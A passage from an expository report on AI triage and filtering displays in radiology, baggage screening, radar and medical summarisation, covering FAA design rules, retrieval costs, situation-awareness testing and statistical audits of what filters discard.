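Whether a finding counts as missed also depends on how "normal" is defined. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that the field has no agreed definition. An old, stable scar may count as abnormal in one study and normal in another. Radiologists also use their reports to recommend further tests. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, and software given only the image can't recommend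 one based on smoking history or symptoms.

The Moscow team proposes that two AI products check each image and that a radiologist read it if either finds something. According to the review, this should eliminate clinically significant errors. That is too optimistic, because two products can miss the same faint abnormality, just as a radiologist and a product can. But the second check would be cheap. The team estimates that it would reduce the cost saving only from 43.7% to 40.4%.

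### Airport baggage

Airports already let bags skip human review on a large scale. In the United States, scanners check hold baggage for explosives, and bags that raise no alarm normally go to the aircraft without anyone viewing their images. Officers view images of the bags that raise an alarm, clear those whose alarms they can explain, and search the rest. At passenger checkpoints, officers have traditionally viewed an image of every cabin bag, sometimes with marks added by software.

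If a hold-baggage scanner fails to raise an alarm for a bomb, no officer has a chance to spot it in the image. Checkpoint officers do have that chance, but they have to look through many harmless bags, and people tend to miss rare items in such searches. Showing officers only the alarms doesn't solve this problem, because nearly all the alarms are false and officers may learn to dismiss them.

An airport could instead send every bag that raises an alarm straight to a hand search and have officers view the images of the rest. Then no officer could wrongly dismiss a correct alarm on the screen, and officers could still catch what the scanner missed. However, the airport would have to search every bag that raised a false alarm and still spend time viewing the images of all the others.

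The task also limits what a scanner can safely clear. Passengers may put a knife in hold baggage, so a scanner that detects only explosives covers the main threat there. It could not clear a cabin bag, where knives are forbidden. Governments keep the detection rates of certified scanners secret, so outsiders can't calculate which arrangement misses fewer bombs. Alarm-only viewing has long been used for hold baggage, which shows that it is workable, but real bombs are too rare for a good safety record to be much evidence of a low miss rate.

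### What regulators allow

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration has a device category for radiology software that performs triage and notifies clinicians. Under its definition, these products do not remove cases from the reading queue, and standard care remains the default for every case. A radiologist therefore still reads unflagged scans as usual. A hospital that stopped reading them would be using the software for a purpose outside that definition, and could not defend that decision by citing the product's clearance for triage.

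The agency allows software to make a screening decision alone in at least one other field. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. No clinician has to interpret the photographs, and patients with a negative result return for another test a year later. A radiology product that ruled cases out would need authorisation for that use. Buyers should look for it in the product's official indications for use, since a sales brochure may describe any of the four designs as triage.

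The company Oxipit has a CE mark, the sign that a product meets European requirements, for software that autonomously reports chest X-rays showing no abnormality. British law does not permit this. Nash and colleagues explain that the United Kingdom's rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off each report. They also cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI. In Moscow, Vasilev and colleagues concluded that regulators would have to change the rules before software could sort X-rays autonomously.

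These rules affect the evidence as well as the products. Where the law requires a person to read every image, researchers can compare the software's decisions with those readings but can't observe what happens when no one reads an image.

### When removal has matched full human review

In the mammography studies, ruling cases out has beaten standard reading when radiologists also had AI support for the remaining cases. The calculated German scenario included the warning, and the Spanish strategy gave both readers AI support. Neither result shows that ruling cases out is better than reading every case with the same support. Based on the Swedish and German figures, a programme that rules cases out would find slightly fewer cancers than one that reads them all with that support. A programme can still reasonably rule cases out to save radiologists' time, but it should weigh the additional missed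 cancers against the time saved.

Skipping human review of the low-risk group would have missed few cancers. Readers found about one in 5,100 examinations in Sweden and between one in 4,300 and one in 7,700 in Germany. These rates apply only to the software, thresholds and women studied. At the Singapore hospital, where one in 20 cleared X-rays was abnormal, skipping human review would have been much harder to defend.

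A system that lets cases skip human review also needs exceptions. In the Swedish trial, women whose examinations had no score received standard reading, and radiologists could recall women who reported symptoms. A design that treats an unscored case as low risk, or ignores a lump because the image looks normal, would not have the same evidence to support it.

None of these mammography studies left women's examinations unread and then counted the interval cancers that followed. The German result is a calculation, and the Spanish trial kept standard reading alongside the AI strategy. The studies also don't show how radiologists perform after months of seeing only the harder cases. Nash and colleagues suggest that such work may be more tiring and that radiologists may lose their sense of what a normal image looks like. A higher prevalence of cancer might help them, but removing the examinations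 rated normal in the German study would have raised it only from 0.6% to about 1.6%.

The comparison changes when prompt human reading isn't available. Nash and colleagues report that the United Kingdom has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and that about 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. For those patients, the alternative to software is a late reading, which is worse than the reading in a trial. Reordering the queue would bring the suspicious images forward, but it would not create time to read the others. If new images keep arriving faster than radiologists can report them, the lowest-scoring ones may never be read, even though the hospital never decided to exclude them from human review.

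## Giving operators a way back to hidden data

Suppressed data can go unseen even when operators are able to retrieve it, just as images at the bottom of a hospital's reading queue go unseen if nobody reaches them. A radar operator may have a key that brings back the other 92 aircraft but never press it, because there is no sign on the screen that they should or because the key opens a slow menu. In the detection formula, *r* (the chance that operators open the hidden list when it holds a signal) is then close to zero, and operators find about as many signals with suppression as with filtering.

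Several features make access more than nominal, and each has a cost.

| Feature | Failure it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A count of hidden items | The operator takes eight aircraft for all the traffic | A line of text that never leaves the screen |
| The rule that hid them | The operator can't tell which hidden items might matter | More text, and time to read it |
| The filter's current setting | The operator misreads a screen that a colleague or the software has changed | A permanent label |
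| Retrieval in one action | The operator relies on memory or gives up | A dedicated key, and clutter while the items are back |
| Automatic restoration | The operator has no reason to ask for an item that has become important | Interruptions, often at busy times |
| Marks for missing or invalid data | The operator takes "not known" for "safe" | Extra symbols, most of them when sensors fail |

### The aviation standard on access to data

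The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) covers some of these features in the standard for its own systems, such as those for air traffic control. The current edition, Ahlstrom's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016), has three relevant rules in its automation chapter, all repeated word for word from the FAA's 2003 text. *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz, 2021) proposes a new version of the chapter that keeps two of them.

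| Rule | 2003 | 2016 | 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data behind a decision aid's processed information should be visible or accessible for checking | 3.14.17 | 5.1.14.17 | 5.1.3.18 |
| The system should indicate when data are incomplete, missing, unreliable or invalid | 3.12.1 | 5.1.12.1 | 5.1.4.11 |
| Automated and other cues should be equally prominent | 3.12.16 | 5.1.12.16 | None |

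All three rules use "should", which makes them weaker than the standard's "shall" rules. One "shall" rule in both editions requires data the user needs to be easily accessible. The 2021 proposal changes that "shall" to "should".

The access rule clearly covers a threat score, since the software derives it from an aircraft's height, speed and heading. It is less clear whether the rule covers software that removes whole aircraft, because it appears among the rules for decision aids. A note to the rule lets designers show data only on request if the data are not critical for operation, which implies that critical data should stay on the screen. Neither edition's access rule limits how many steps or seconds a request may take, so a buyer should write such a limit into the contract. The standard also leaves room for filtering, since a note in the 2003 text accepts that users may have no access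 at all to data they don't need.

The rule on equal prominence is meant to counter automation bias. If a radar display shows the threat score in large red digits and the aircraft's height and speed in small grey ones, the operator may read only the score. If all three are equally easy to read, the operator can check whether the height and speed support the score. Designers can still use highlighting, and the same chapter advises them to cue the most important information when it has to be updated quickly. A designer can follow both rules by showing a suspicious aircraft in red and making its height and speed as legible as its threat score.

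Suppression is harder to reconcile with equal prominence, because a reading that operators must press a key to see is less prominent than a score on the screen. The readings should stay in view at least for the eight aircraft that remain on the display. The 2003 text bases the rule on work by Mosier and Skitka and says only that equal salience "may" suppress the bias. This support is modest, but it agrees with Wickens's simulation, in which people with a side view of the traffic coped better with wrong advice. Cardosi and colleagues left the rule out of their proposed chapter, but the 2016 edition, which is still the FAA's latest, contains it.

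### Showing what is hidden and why

The line "92 hidden" takes up little space, but operators who see it every day will soon stop reading it. A breakdown by rule, such as "60 on air routes, 25 flying away, 7 not scored", gives them more to act on. At three seconds per aircraft, an operator can check the seven unscored ones in 21 seconds, while checking all 92 takes more than four and a half minutes. An operator who hears on the radio about a small aircraft on an air route also knows which group to open. Without such a tip, the breakdown doesn't help much in finding the fifth threat, which is in the air-route group, the largest and most innocent-looking of the three.

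The labels have to be short, so they can't state each rule exactly. Under the FAA standard, a system that provides explanations should start with a brief one and give more detail on request. The label "On air routes" could open a fuller statement of the rule, including how far an aircraft may stray from the centre of the route before the software stops hiding it. Operators need that figure to judge what the group might contain, but not while they are tracking a threat.

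The filter's setting also needs a label, because the same picture means different things under different settings. Eight aircraft on an unfiltered screen indicate light traffic, but on a filtered one they may be eight threats. According to the 2016 edition, displays should make clear which mode is in use. Cardosi and colleagues recommend "highly salient" features, such as a coloured border around a filtered radar picture. The border takes up a colour and some of the operator's attention, so it works best if the unfiltered screen has no border.

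When a filtered screen is empty, the operator also can't tell whether the night is quiet or the computer has frozen. Under the 2016 standard, automation that runs for long periods without incident should give some sign that it is still monitoring. On the radar display, the time of the latest sweep would do this, as would a live count of hidden aircraft.

### Poor information that pilots did not notice

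The case for these labels rests on design reasoning, and the closest experiment gives a reason for caution. In *Interaction of Automation Visibility and Information Quality in Flight Deck Information Automation*, Dorneich, Dudley and colleagues (2017) tested whether pilots notice poor information more easily when they can see more of how the automation works. The pilots used software that helped them decide when and where to divert a flight. According to Iowa State University, the software accounted for how a diversion would affect the airline's later schedules for aircraft, crew, maintenance and passengers. The researchers varied the quality of the information, how much of the automation's processing pilots could see, and the complexity of the display.

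Pilots found poor information hard to detect even at the highest level of visibility. When information was missing and their workload was high, they tended to choose the plan that the software ranked first, even though it was not the best. Poor information lowered their trust in the automation, but greater visibility offset this. This is worrying because greater visibility may restore an operator's trust in a result that is still missing information.

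The experiment concerned ranked plans rather than hidden items, so it doesn't show that pilots would overlook a count or a specific warning. It does suggest that showing pilots how the software works in general is a poor substitute for marking the affected result. If the software has no weather data for one airport, it could display "weather unknown" beside that airport and leave it unranked. Pilots would then have to address the missing data before accepting the plan. Dorneich and colleagues add that designers should weigh any extra information against the time and attention pilots need to process it.

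By the same reasoning, a radar display should show by default any aircraft that the software could not score, including the seven in the example. The Swedish breast-screening trial treated unscored mammograms in a similar way. An area without radar coverage should look different from an area without aircraft, perhaps with hatching. When a sensor fails, many marks will appear at once, so a single message about the sensor may help the operator more than 50 identical warnings.

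The A330's stall warning went silent when it lacked valid data. A mark such as "stall warning unavailable" would have distinguished "no valid data" from "no stall". But it would also have added a message to a screen already showing several faults, and nobody knows whether the crew would have read it.

### Small retrieval costs

Even operators who know that data are hidden may not retrieve them if doing so takes a little effort. In *Soft constraints in interactive behavior* (Gray and Fu, 2004), 72 students programmed a simulated video recorder. One group could see each show's times, day and channel just below the recorder. For another group, a grey box covered each detail until the student clicked on it. The third group had to memorise the details before starting.

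Gray and Fu estimated that a glance at a visible detail took about half a second, while moving the mouse to a box and clicking took one to one and a half seconds. They estimated that recalling a poorly learned detail took between half a second and one second, so memory was often faster than clicking, though less reliable. The students who had memorised the details made the fewest errors, even though the others could look them up at any time. In attempts that ended correctly, 75% of students with grey boxes had left at least one setting unfinished and gone back to it, compared with 50% of those with the details in view and 42% of those who had memorised them. Students with grey boxes did not need significantly more attempts than those who could see everything, so the effect of the click itself is uncertain from this experiment.

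A later set of experiments isolates that effect better. In Gray, Sims and colleagues' *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis*, students copied a pattern of eight coloured blocks that stayed covered until they chose to look at it. The table shows how often they uncovered it.

| How students uncovered the pattern | Average looks per pattern |
|---|---|
| Holding down a key | 6.8 |
| Moving the mouse onto it | 6.4 |
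| Moving the mouse onto it and waiting one second | 4.1 |
| Clicking a button as large as the pattern's window | 5.1 |
| Clicking a medium-sized button | 4.2 |
| Clicking a tiny button | 3.5 |

The first three rows come from one experiment and the last three from another. A one-second delay cut the number of looks by more than a third, and a smaller button cut it by almost as much. In another experiment, people looked steadily less often as the delay rose from zero to 3.2 seconds. The researchers attribute this to people choosing whichever method takes the least time, whether it uses the hands, the eyes or memory. Gray, Schoelles and Myers (2004) found that small changes in the time or effort needed to access information also altered how people made decisions in a task where the situation kept changing.

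People who look less often can remember more from each look. Students who had to wait a second to look did so for longer and placed about three blocks correctly after their first look, instead of two. *Improving Memory after Interruption* (Morgan, Patrick and colleagues) examined whether designers could use this effect by making information harder to reach, so that people commit more of it to memory. *Exploiting the soft constraints hypothesis to mitigate interruption effects* (Patrick, Morgan and Smy) reports that this reduced forgetting after interruptions in a copying task, though the task took longer. In problem-solving tasks, it led people to plan more before acting.

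This benefit depends on the information staying the same. The pattern of blocks did not change while students copied it, but aircraft keep moving, so a radar operator who relies on memory will soon be wrong about their positions. The students also knew that the covered window held what they needed, whereas a radar operator can only suspect that one of the 92 hidden aircraft matters, so a small delay may discourage the operator even more from retrieving the data.

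By a rough calculation, a slow menu could remove more than a third of suppression's advantage over filtering. In the earlier example, with software that catches 80% of signals, suppression found 78.4% of all signals, four percentage points more than filtering, assuming operators opened the hidden list half the time. If a one-second delay reduced *r* in the same proportion as it reduced looks at the blocks, *r* would fall from 0.50 to 0.32 and the share of signals found would drop to 77%.

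Holding down a key is a promising way to retrieve hidden data. Operators looked at the data as often with this method as with any other, and the clutter disappears when they let go. The hidden aircraft should reappear in their places on the map, because with a separate list the operator would have to match names to positions. Holding a key ties up one hand, so longer searches need a way to lock the full picture on. *Information Management on the Flight Deck of Highly Automated Aircraft* lists the excessive effort of getting to information among the concerns about modern airliners, along with overload and a failure to notice important changes. Moving data into menus to reduce overload can make the other two problems worse.

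### Restoring items when conditions change

Quick retrieval doesn't help an operator who has no reason to retrieve anything. The aircraft that turned towards the warship stayed hidden for four minutes, until its threat score passed 60. The software had hidden it partly because it was on an air route, which was no longer true once it turned. A rule that restores an aircraft when the reason for hiding it no longer applies would have shown it four minutes earlier, whatever its score. Under the same rule, the software in the pump example would bring back the low-flow alarm if the flow stayed low after the standby pump started.

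When a display restores a hidden item, it should also show the item's recent history. An aircraft that reappears over open sea looks as if it has just arrived, so the display should draw its path over the past few minutes, including any turns. A restored alarm should show both when the fault began and when the alarm reappeared. Otherwise the fault will seem to follow events that it preceded. The 2016 FAA standard recommends that warning systems let operators identify the first event in a series, which a crew can't do if restored alarms show only when they reappeared.

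Automatic restoration interrupts people most in a disturbance, when many conditions change at once. The FAA standard advises designers to briefly highlight data that change in an automatic update, but also to queue incoming messages so that they don't disrupt the work in hand. One compromise is to restore serious items immediately and add the others to a count that the operator can open between tasks.

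Items close to a threshold can also flicker. If an aircraft's score wavers between 58 and 62, a single threshold of 60 makes it appear and vanish repeatedly. A second, lower threshold for hiding aircraft prevents this. An aircraft then appears at 60 and disappears only when its score drops below 50, which leaves a few extra aircraft on the screen.

The Brookhaven alarm system could bring suppressed alarms back, but the trials can't show how well this works, because no crew depended on a hidden alarm.

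### Filters set by the operator or by the software

Operators who set a filter themselves know what they have hidden and can match it to the task. An operator looking for the ship's helicopter can hide everything above 3,000 feet for a minute. But setting filters takes time, as it did for the people who switched map layers on and off in Yeh and Wickens's experiment. Operators also forget to reset them. The altitude filter becomes dangerous if it is still on ten minutes later, or if the next person on shift doesn't know about it. Operators who filter for their current goal also run into the problem Endsley warned about.

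Software can adjust a filter faster than a busy person, who may also forget to turn it off, but the software's changes may surprise the user. Under the FAA's 2003 text, users should be able to decide when and how to use a decision aid, and automation that adapts to the situation should not step in unexpectedly. A note to that rule adds that users prefer to be in control, but that the system may have to act first when workload rises quickly. Under another rule, the automation should step in once the user is ignoring a critical amount of information. The designer has to define that amount for each system.

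Operators may be poor judges of how a system-set filter affects them. Cardosi and colleagues cite studies in which air traffic controllers who only monitored traffic had lower situation awareness than those who controlled it, yet both groups rated their awareness the same. Those studies were about the controllers' role, not filters, but they are a reason not to rely on operators' word that a filter hides nothing they need.

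The software should propose changes for the operator to accept, so that the operator knows about each change and can refuse it. When traffic builds up, for example, the display could offer to hide the 60 aircraft on air routes with one key press. The offer should lapse if the operator ignores it, since an operator too busy to answer would also miss the disappearance of 60 aircraft. Filters that operators set themselves should expire after a few minutes or at the end of a shift. Some operators will find this irritating, so a warning shortly before the filter expires should let them renew it.

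### Machine-written summaries as filters

A summary of a long document also hides data. A doctor who reads ten lines about a patient sees only what the software selected from perhaps 40 pages, and can't tell from those lines what it left out. This is filtering if the doctor has only the summary, but suppression if the full record is one click away.

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now write many such summaries. They can invent statements or omit facts, and a doctor is much less likely to catch an omission. An invented statement may seem odd enough for the doctor to check, but a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy reads exactly like one for a patient who has no allergy to penicillin.

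*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025) measured how often language models invented or left out information when writing notes from medical consultations. Clinicians compared the notes with the transcripts across 18 versions of the system. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something the consultation did not support, and the clinicians rated 84 of these as major errors. Of the sentences in the transcripts, the models wrongly left out 1,712 (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions were major. An invented sentence was more likely to be a major error, but there were more than three times as many major omissions. Clinicians found the omissions only by comparing the notes with the transcripts, which a doctor in a busy clinic would not do.

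Many products attach a link to each sentence of a summary so that readers can check the source, but readers may seldom use these links. In 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that people who saw an AI summary in their Google results clicked a link in it on only 1% of visits. A doctor has more reason to check than someone looking up a recipe, but also less time, and the block-copying experiments suggest that even a short delay would deter some doctors from checking.

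Source links also can't reveal an omission, because they only lead from sentences in the summary to the passages behind them. If the summary leaves out an allergy, a doctor can click every link and still not find it. Links help with catching invented statements and misreadings, but a buyer should not count them as a safeguard against omissions.

Designers can make some omissions visible with fixed headings. If every summary has a line for allergies, the software must fill it with a finding, or with "none recorded" or "not checked", and readers will notice if it is blank. The summary can include in full any short lists that matter in every case, such as allergies and current medicines. It should also state what the software read, for example "12 of 15 documents, three scans unreadable", which is like marking missing data on a radar screen. These measures lengthen the summary and protect only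 the kinds of information that someone thought to give a heading.

The software can open the full record with the passages it used in the summary in one shade and those it passed over in another. This turns the filter back into highlighting, so the reader has to skim the unused passages for anything that matters. That would take too long for every patient, but a doctor could do it before an operation or when the summary doesn't match the patient in the room.

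## Testing for missed signals before and after introduction

Before choosing a display, designers can run tests with operators to see whether they retrieve hidden data and how many signals they still miss. But a test lasting a few days contains too few signals to reveal rare misses, so someone also has to keep checking for them after the display goes into service.

### Comparing four displays on the same scenarios

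The test needs a display with no aid, one with highlighting, one with suppression and one with filtering. Without the unaided display, a designer could pick the better of two aids that both make operators perform worse. All four should use the same scenarios, so that differences in the results come from the display. If time allows, the designer should test each aid at more than one threshold, because the best threshold for highlighting may be too high for filtering.

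An operator who sees a scenario twice will remember where the threat was. To avoid repeats, the designer can divide the scenarios into four matched sets and rotate which set goes with which display. One group of operators sees set A with no aid and set B with highlighting, the next group sees set B with no aid, and so on. The order of the displays should rotate too, since people improve with practice and get tired.

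For the warship, suppose 24 operators each complete 16 half-hour sessions, matching the number of trials each crew completed in the Brookhaven alarm experiment. Each operator uses each display for four sessions, two with light traffic, and two with heavy traffic and extra radio work. Testing only light sessions would make highlighting look better than it is, because operators neglect unmarked items most when they are busy. Each session contains ten threats, and the software misses two of them.

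Operators first need several practice sessions with the software at its usual accuracy, so that they come to trust it as much as they would in service. Without this practice, the test measures how cautious people are with unfamiliar software. Each operator's first automation miss needs separate analysis, because operators may watch the unmarked aircraft more closely afterward.

The scenarios should also include signals that the designers did not foresee. People who did not help write the software's rules should devise these signals and keep them secret from those who did. They might add a new type of drone, or an airliner making an emergency landing at sea. A signal can surprise each operator only once, so only six of the 24 operators would encounter it on each display. Six is enough to detect a large difference between displays but not a small one.

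The threats must be hard enough that operators miss some without an aid. The Brookhaven crews handled every disturbance, which left little room for a better alarm system to help. Ten threats in half an hour is far more than a real crew would meet. Because of the prevalence effect, the test will therefore probably overestimate detection in service. Some long sessions with a single threat would help measure the size of that overestimate. Where the work allows it, designers can instead insert test cases into the normal workload, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms.

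### What to measure

| Measure | What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The share of signals that operators report, counted separately for those the software caught and those it missed | Estimating *c*, *u* and *f* in the detection formulas |
| Time | The delay between a signal's appearance in the raw data and the operator's report | Comparing how much warning each display leaves |
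| False alarms | Harmless items that operators report | Telling better detection from a greater readiness to say "yes" |
| Retrieval | Whether operators open the hidden list while it holds a signal, and whether they then spot the signal | Estimating *r* and *s* for suppression |
| Situation awareness | Answers to questions about the whole situation | Finding gaps in knowledge that have not yet caused a miss |

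Response times are easy to measure wrongly. The aircraft that turned towards the warship appeared on the filtered display four minutes after its turn. If an operator reports it five seconds later, the response time is five seconds measured from the symbol's appearance, but just over four minutes measured from the turn. Averaging response times only for detected threats is also misleading, because a display that causes operators to miss the hardest threats will look fast. It is safer to compare the share of all threats reported within a fixed time, such as five minutes.

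Even a test of this size gives only rough estimates. If half the sessions supply the detection figures, each display has 96 automation misses. If operators find 40% of these misses with highlighting, the 95% interval for *u* runs from about 30% to 50%. The interval widens once the designer allows for repeated results from the same people.

### Freezing the simulation to question operators

The best-known test of situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the screens and asks questions. On the warship, the operator might have to say where the low, slow aircraft is, whether it is behaving like civil traffic and when it will come within range. These questions test perception, understanding and anticipation. The experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's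 records, or with an expert's judgement where the records don't contain the answer.

Endsley gives rules for these tests in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). Operators first practise on three to five freezes. In the test itself, no freeze comes in the first three to five minutes or within a minute of another. Each freeze uses a random selection from the full list of questions about what operators need to know, because people who can guess the questions shift their attention to the information needed to answer them. Endsley found that 30 to 60 answers per question were enough for each display. If the other half of the warship sessions have three freezes each, every display gets 144 freezes. Asking ten of 30 possible questions at each freeze would then give an average of 48 answers per question for each display.

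The questions must cover all 100 aircraft, including those that a display hides. An operator could easily memorise eight aircraft and score well on questions about them without knowing where the helicopter is.

de Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, describe six problems with the method. The most serious for this comparison is that blanking the screens tests memory, whereas people normally rely on a display to hold information for them. They cite a planning experiment in which SAGAT scores fell as teams received richer means of communication, so the scores favoured voice alone. A full radar display could suffer in the same way, because an operator who can read an airliner's height at a glance has no reason to memorise it.

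The Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM, avoids this problem by asking questions while the displays stay on and timing the answers. It gives operators credit for knowing where to look. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) found that SPAM was intrusive in 40% of the studies examined, and that SAGAT detected expected differences in situation awareness in 94% of studies, compared with 64% for SPAM. The 94% comes from the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, according to Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Situation Awareness*. Across all 152 studies, it was 85.5%. Both figures could be too high if researchers tend not to publish studies in which the expected difference did not appear.

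Freezes might also disturb the operators' work. Endsley tested this with six former fighter pilots who flew 90 simulated missions. In a third of the missions the simulation froze, in another third the pilots expected a freeze that never came, and in the rest they knew there would be none. The numbers of aircraft they shot down and lost did not differ significantly, but six pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect. Moens and colleagues found conflicting evidence in later reviews, though they still recommend SAGAT as the best current practice. Running half the sessions without freezes guards against the problem. The retrieval figures should also come from those sessions, since a question about a hidden aircraft reminds operators to look for hidden aircraft.

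High SAGAT scores do not guarantee that operators will detect threats, so tests also need to count missed threats. Awareness scores can then help explain why operators missed them. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 38 papers from Endsley's review. Endsley had averaged only the correlations with performance that were statistically significant or nearly so, which gave about 0.46 across the measures. Including all 241 reported correlations lowered the average to 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate association.

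de Winter and colleagues propose tracking eye movements instead. They had 86 people watch six dials and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. People who more often looked at a dial during a crossing detected many more crossings (a correlation of 0.78), while their answers during freezes barely predicted performance. But nobody can reliably notice a crossing without looking at the dial, so the strong correlation is not surprising. Eye-tracking is still useful on a highlighted display, where it can show whether operators looked at the green aircraft.

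Researchers at Halden adapted SAGAT for nuclear control rooms. They ask participants whether readings have risen, fallen or stayed the same, and score the answers as hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. In one trial, described in Garland and Endsley's volume, the researchers stopped an alarm list from updating for part of each scenario. The three better-qualified participants scored worse just after the list started updating again. The researchers suggest that a live list alongside a graphical overview gave these participants too much to take in. Three people are too few to confirm that explanation, but the method did detect a possible drawback of showing more information.

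### Why rare misses need large samples

Suppose the software catches every signal in a test. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent signals is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, if *n* is above 30.

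A designer therefore needs 300 signals without a miss to support a miss rate below 1%, and 3,000 to support a rate below 0.1%. If there is one miss, the designer needs about 475 signals to support a rate below 1%.

The signals must also be independent. Repeating a scenario with other operators, as at Brookhaven, doesn't test the software again. The warship test presented 960 threats on each display, but only 160 different ones. Even if the software had caught all 160, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 1.9%, not the 0.3% that 960 independent threats would give.

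An overall bound can hide a weakness with one kind of signal. If 300 signals are split evenly among ten kinds, the bound for each kind, based on 30 signals, is about 10%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same calculation for age and sex groups in drug trials.

Designers can collect larger samples by running the software on recorded data, without operators. At the cancer rates in Swedish and German breast screening, a sample of 300 cancers would require 50,000 to 60,000 examinations. The recordings must not include any that the developers used to build the software. The test can count only the signals that somebody eventually found.

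Small differences between displays are even harder to measure. In the earlier example, when the software caught 95% of signals, the detection rate was just under one percentage point higher with filtering than with highlighting. A direct comparison would need more than 20,000 signals on each display to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. When the calculated difference is that small, it makes more sense to choose on other grounds, such as how well each design works for new kinds of signal.

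### Sampling what the filter discards

Operators at a filtered display get no feedback about its misses, so a year without a reported miss is poor evidence that there were none. Some misses are discovered later, for example when a woman finds a lump, but others never are. Estimating the number of misses requires examining a random sample of the discarded items, so the system must keep those items in enough detail for a reviewer to judge each one.

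Suppose a filter receives 100,000 items and passes 20,000, which contain 950 signals. Reviewers examine a random 2,000 of the 80,000 discarded items and find two signals. That is 0.1% of the sample, which implies about 80 signals among all the discarded items. Recall, the share of all signals that the filter passes, is then

950 / (950 + 80) = 92%

Recall is the same quantity as *a* in the detection formulas. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on only two signals found in the sample. The 95% interval for the share of signals among the discarded items runs from about 0.012% to 0.36%, or from 10 to 289 missed signals, so recall could be from about 77% to 99%. A buyer who requires 90% recall can't tell from this sample whether the filter is good enough.

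Finding no signals in the sample would not prove that the filter had caught them all. By the 3/*n* rule, there could still be 120 signals among the discarded items, which would put recall at 89%. A sample of 8,000 that contained eight signals would give the same estimate of 92%, with a narrower interval of about 86% to 96%.

The right sample size depends on how many signals the filter passes, the recall required and the expected rate of signals among the discarded items, as ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate for TAR* explains for document searches. For 90% recall, the filter in the example could miss at most 105 signals, or 0.13% of what it discards. To support a claim of 90% recall, reviewers would need to examine about 2,300 discarded items without finding a signal.

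Reviewers who know that the filter discarded every item in front of them will expect to find nothing. The organiser should mix in unlabelled items that the filter passed, including known signals, to keep the reviewers alert and measure how many signals they miss. If they miss one in five, the estimate of 80 signals missed by the filter rises to 100.

### The same audit in legal document review

Lawyers have long faced this problem. A company in a lawsuit may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection too large to read, so it uses search terms or software to filter out most of the collection. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), Blair and Maron tested a search system on roughly 350,000 pages of legal documents. It retrieved less than 20% of the relevant documents, although the lawyers wanted at least 75%. According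 to Salton (1986), about three-quarters of the documents it retrieved were relevant, so the results could have looked good to anyone who saw only those.

Lawyers now call a sample of the discarded documents an elusion test, and the share of relevant documents in it the elusion rate. A low rate means little without the number of relevant documents, or signals, that were found. Favro, in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023), describes a test from a patent dispute between the companies Deal Genius and O2COOL. Deal Genius examined 2,397 discarded documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%, well below the 2% that Favro gives as an example of an acceptable limit. But it had discarded 662,502 documents, so the rate implied that about 530 of them were relevant, almost ten times the 54 it had just handed over from its searches.

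A further search for the product combined with two people's names then found 28 relevant documents that were not in the sample. Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle such disputes, took this as a reason to doubt the elusion test. However, a random sample of that size would miss all 28 about nine times in ten. The sample may have been sound but too small to find a small group of similar documents.

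Sampling only the discarded items also misses mistakes by the people who read the rest. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example in which recall appears to be 76% but falls to 37% after a check of the documents that people had already read. It also describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which the software reported 100% recall because a sample of its discards contained no relevant documents. When an expert judged a sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier decisions, recall was 64%, because human reviewers had wrongly rejected relevant documents.

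A federal court ordered sampling of both read and unread documents in a 2018 case about chicken prices, and a judge followed that method in an insulin-pricing case in April 2025. The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter audits, but the reasoning also applies to displays. The count of 950 signals in the worked example must come from a careful check of the items the filter passed, because operators' reports include false alarms and omit misses. If operators detect 93% of those 950, they find about 884 of the estimated 1,030 signals, or 86%, a measure Grossman and Cormack call end-to-end recall.

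### When to repeat the audit

The first audit should take place while operators still see the full display, so they have a chance to catch what the filter would have removed. After that, a modest sample every month reveals changes sooner than one large sample a year. Auditors can combine results from several months if nothing important has changed.

The organisation should decide in advance what result would make it switch the filter off. Suppose 0.1% of discarded items are normally signals, so a monthly sample of 2,000 contains two on average. The organisation might decide to return to the full display if a sample contains six or more. Chance alone would trigger this about once in 60 months. If the filter started missing four times as many signals, the first month's sample would reach six about 80% of the time. If the number missed only doubled, it would reach six about 20% of the time,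 so the organisation should also watch the running total.

Some changes justify a return to the full display without waiting for a sample:

- a new software version or threshold
- a new or faulty sensor
- different traffic, patients or baggage from those in the last audit
- a new definition of what counts as a signal
- a credible report of a new kind of threat

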